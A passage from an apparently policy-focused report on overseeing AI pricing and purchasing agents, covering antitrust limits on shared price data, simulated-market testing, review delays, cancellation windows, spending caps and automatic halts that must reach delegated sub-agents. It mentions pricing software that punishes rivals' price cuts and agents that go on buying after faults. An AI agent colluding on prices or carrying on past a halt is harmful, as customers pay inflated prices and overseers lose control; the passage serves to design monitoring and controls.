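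The petrol study was possible because German stations have had to report every price change to a public body since 2013. The same data let drivers find cheap petrol and let pricing software track rivals' prices. A public feed of valve prices could likewise help both buyers and competing sellers, so it may be safer to give detailed prices only to the authority.

Companies should be careful about pooling the data themselves. The American Antitrust Institute (2025), a research and advocacy group, explains that sharing sensitive prices with a common intermediary can violate US competition law, especially if the data are detailed, identifiable, non-public or about future prices. In lawsuits over rents, hotel rooms and health insurance payments, plaintiffs allege that competitors gave such data to a shared pricing company and accepted its recommended prices. A shared audit log should therefore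 hold salted hashes instead of readable prices.

The law is less clear when each company uses its own agent and nobody exchanges secret data. Clark and Ershov note that competition authorities have mostly looked for communication between companies, so adopting pricing software independently would not break the law in most places. They suggest a census of who uses which software, and testing the software in simulated markets before companies deploy it. An authority could then flag a program that punishes every price cut. Findings by Bichler and colleagues suggest that these tests should use the company's actual settings and several kinds of rival, because testing the model alone could miss the problem.

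Authorities have begun to ask companies to understand their systems. In May 2026, Daniel Glad, a senior official for criminal enforcement in the US Justice Department's antitrust division, said that a company has no serious compliance programme if nobody there understands its pricing technology. Fish and colleagues quote his warning that "'The model did it' is not compliance." His remarks concern compliance and do not make high prices illegal when companies reach them without an agreement.

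### Cancellation windows, delays and halts

Finding a fault is of little use if nobody can act on it. Reid and colleagues say that reviewers need the authority to stop an agent, withdraw its access to tools and undo actions it has prepared but not yet carried out. When the agents belong to different companies, how much of this one company can do alone depends on when it acts.

**A delay before acceptance** is under the buyer's control. Its software can hold an acceptance for an hour while a person reviews it. During that hour, the offer may expire or the supplier may sell the valves to somebody else. If the buyer holds only the deals that its checker flags, it delays 109 in 10,000.

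**A cancellation window after acceptance** needs the supplier's consent. If agents reach an agreement in 80 seconds, as in NEC's trial, a 24-hour window makes the process about 1,000 times longer. The delay hardly matters for valves that take three weeks to arrive, but it makes no sense for a hotel room needed that night. The window also lets the buyer cancel if prices fall. To limit this, the companies could allow cancellation only for defined errors, such as a total above the mandate, or charge a fee. A 1% fee would be €510, which the buyer would pay to avoid a €3,000 mistake but not to save €200.

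**An automatic halt** limits the damage from repeated faults. An agent that makes 50 purchases an hour at €5,000 each commits €250,000 an hour, or €6 million a day. A cap on hourly spending can stop it before anyone understands what has gone wrong. The halt must also reach any agents the first agent has delegated work to, or they may carry on buying. The halt does not cancel acceptances the agent has already sent.

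Halting an agent after every alarm would waste time. At 50 purchases an hour, 10,000 deals take 200 hours. If each of the 109 alarms stopped the agent for ten minutes, it would lose about 18 hours, almost all of them to false alarms. It makes more sense to hold just the suspicious deal and halt the agent only when alarms come unusually close together or spending passes the cap.

### Who pays when both companies profit?

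The buyer has good reason to spend €545 reviewing alarms that save it €27,000, but that reason disappears if somebody else bears the loss. Suppose the buyer resells the valves at cost plus 20%. If its customers still buy them, it earns €9,600 when the valves cost €48,000 and €10,200 when they cost €51,000. The supplier and the buyer both gain from the higher price, which the customers pay.

A marketplace could charge every deal a few cents for monitoring, but if it earns a commission on sales, it also profits from high prices. An auditor whom the two companies choose and pay has a similar conflict of interest. The remaining option is a body that does not depend on the companies for income, such as a public authority, and has a legal right to the data. The German petrol rules work roughly this way, since stations must report their prices whether or not they benefit from the scrutiny.

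Lawmakers could also put more of the cost on companies that use pricing software. Clark and Ershov report that Germany's Monopolies Commission, which advises the government, suggested one way to do this in 2018. If evidence of harm grew, companies caught in prohibited conduct could be required to prove that their algorithms did not contribute to it. A supplier would then have to keep its agent's settings and price histories at its own expense, because without them it could not defend itself.
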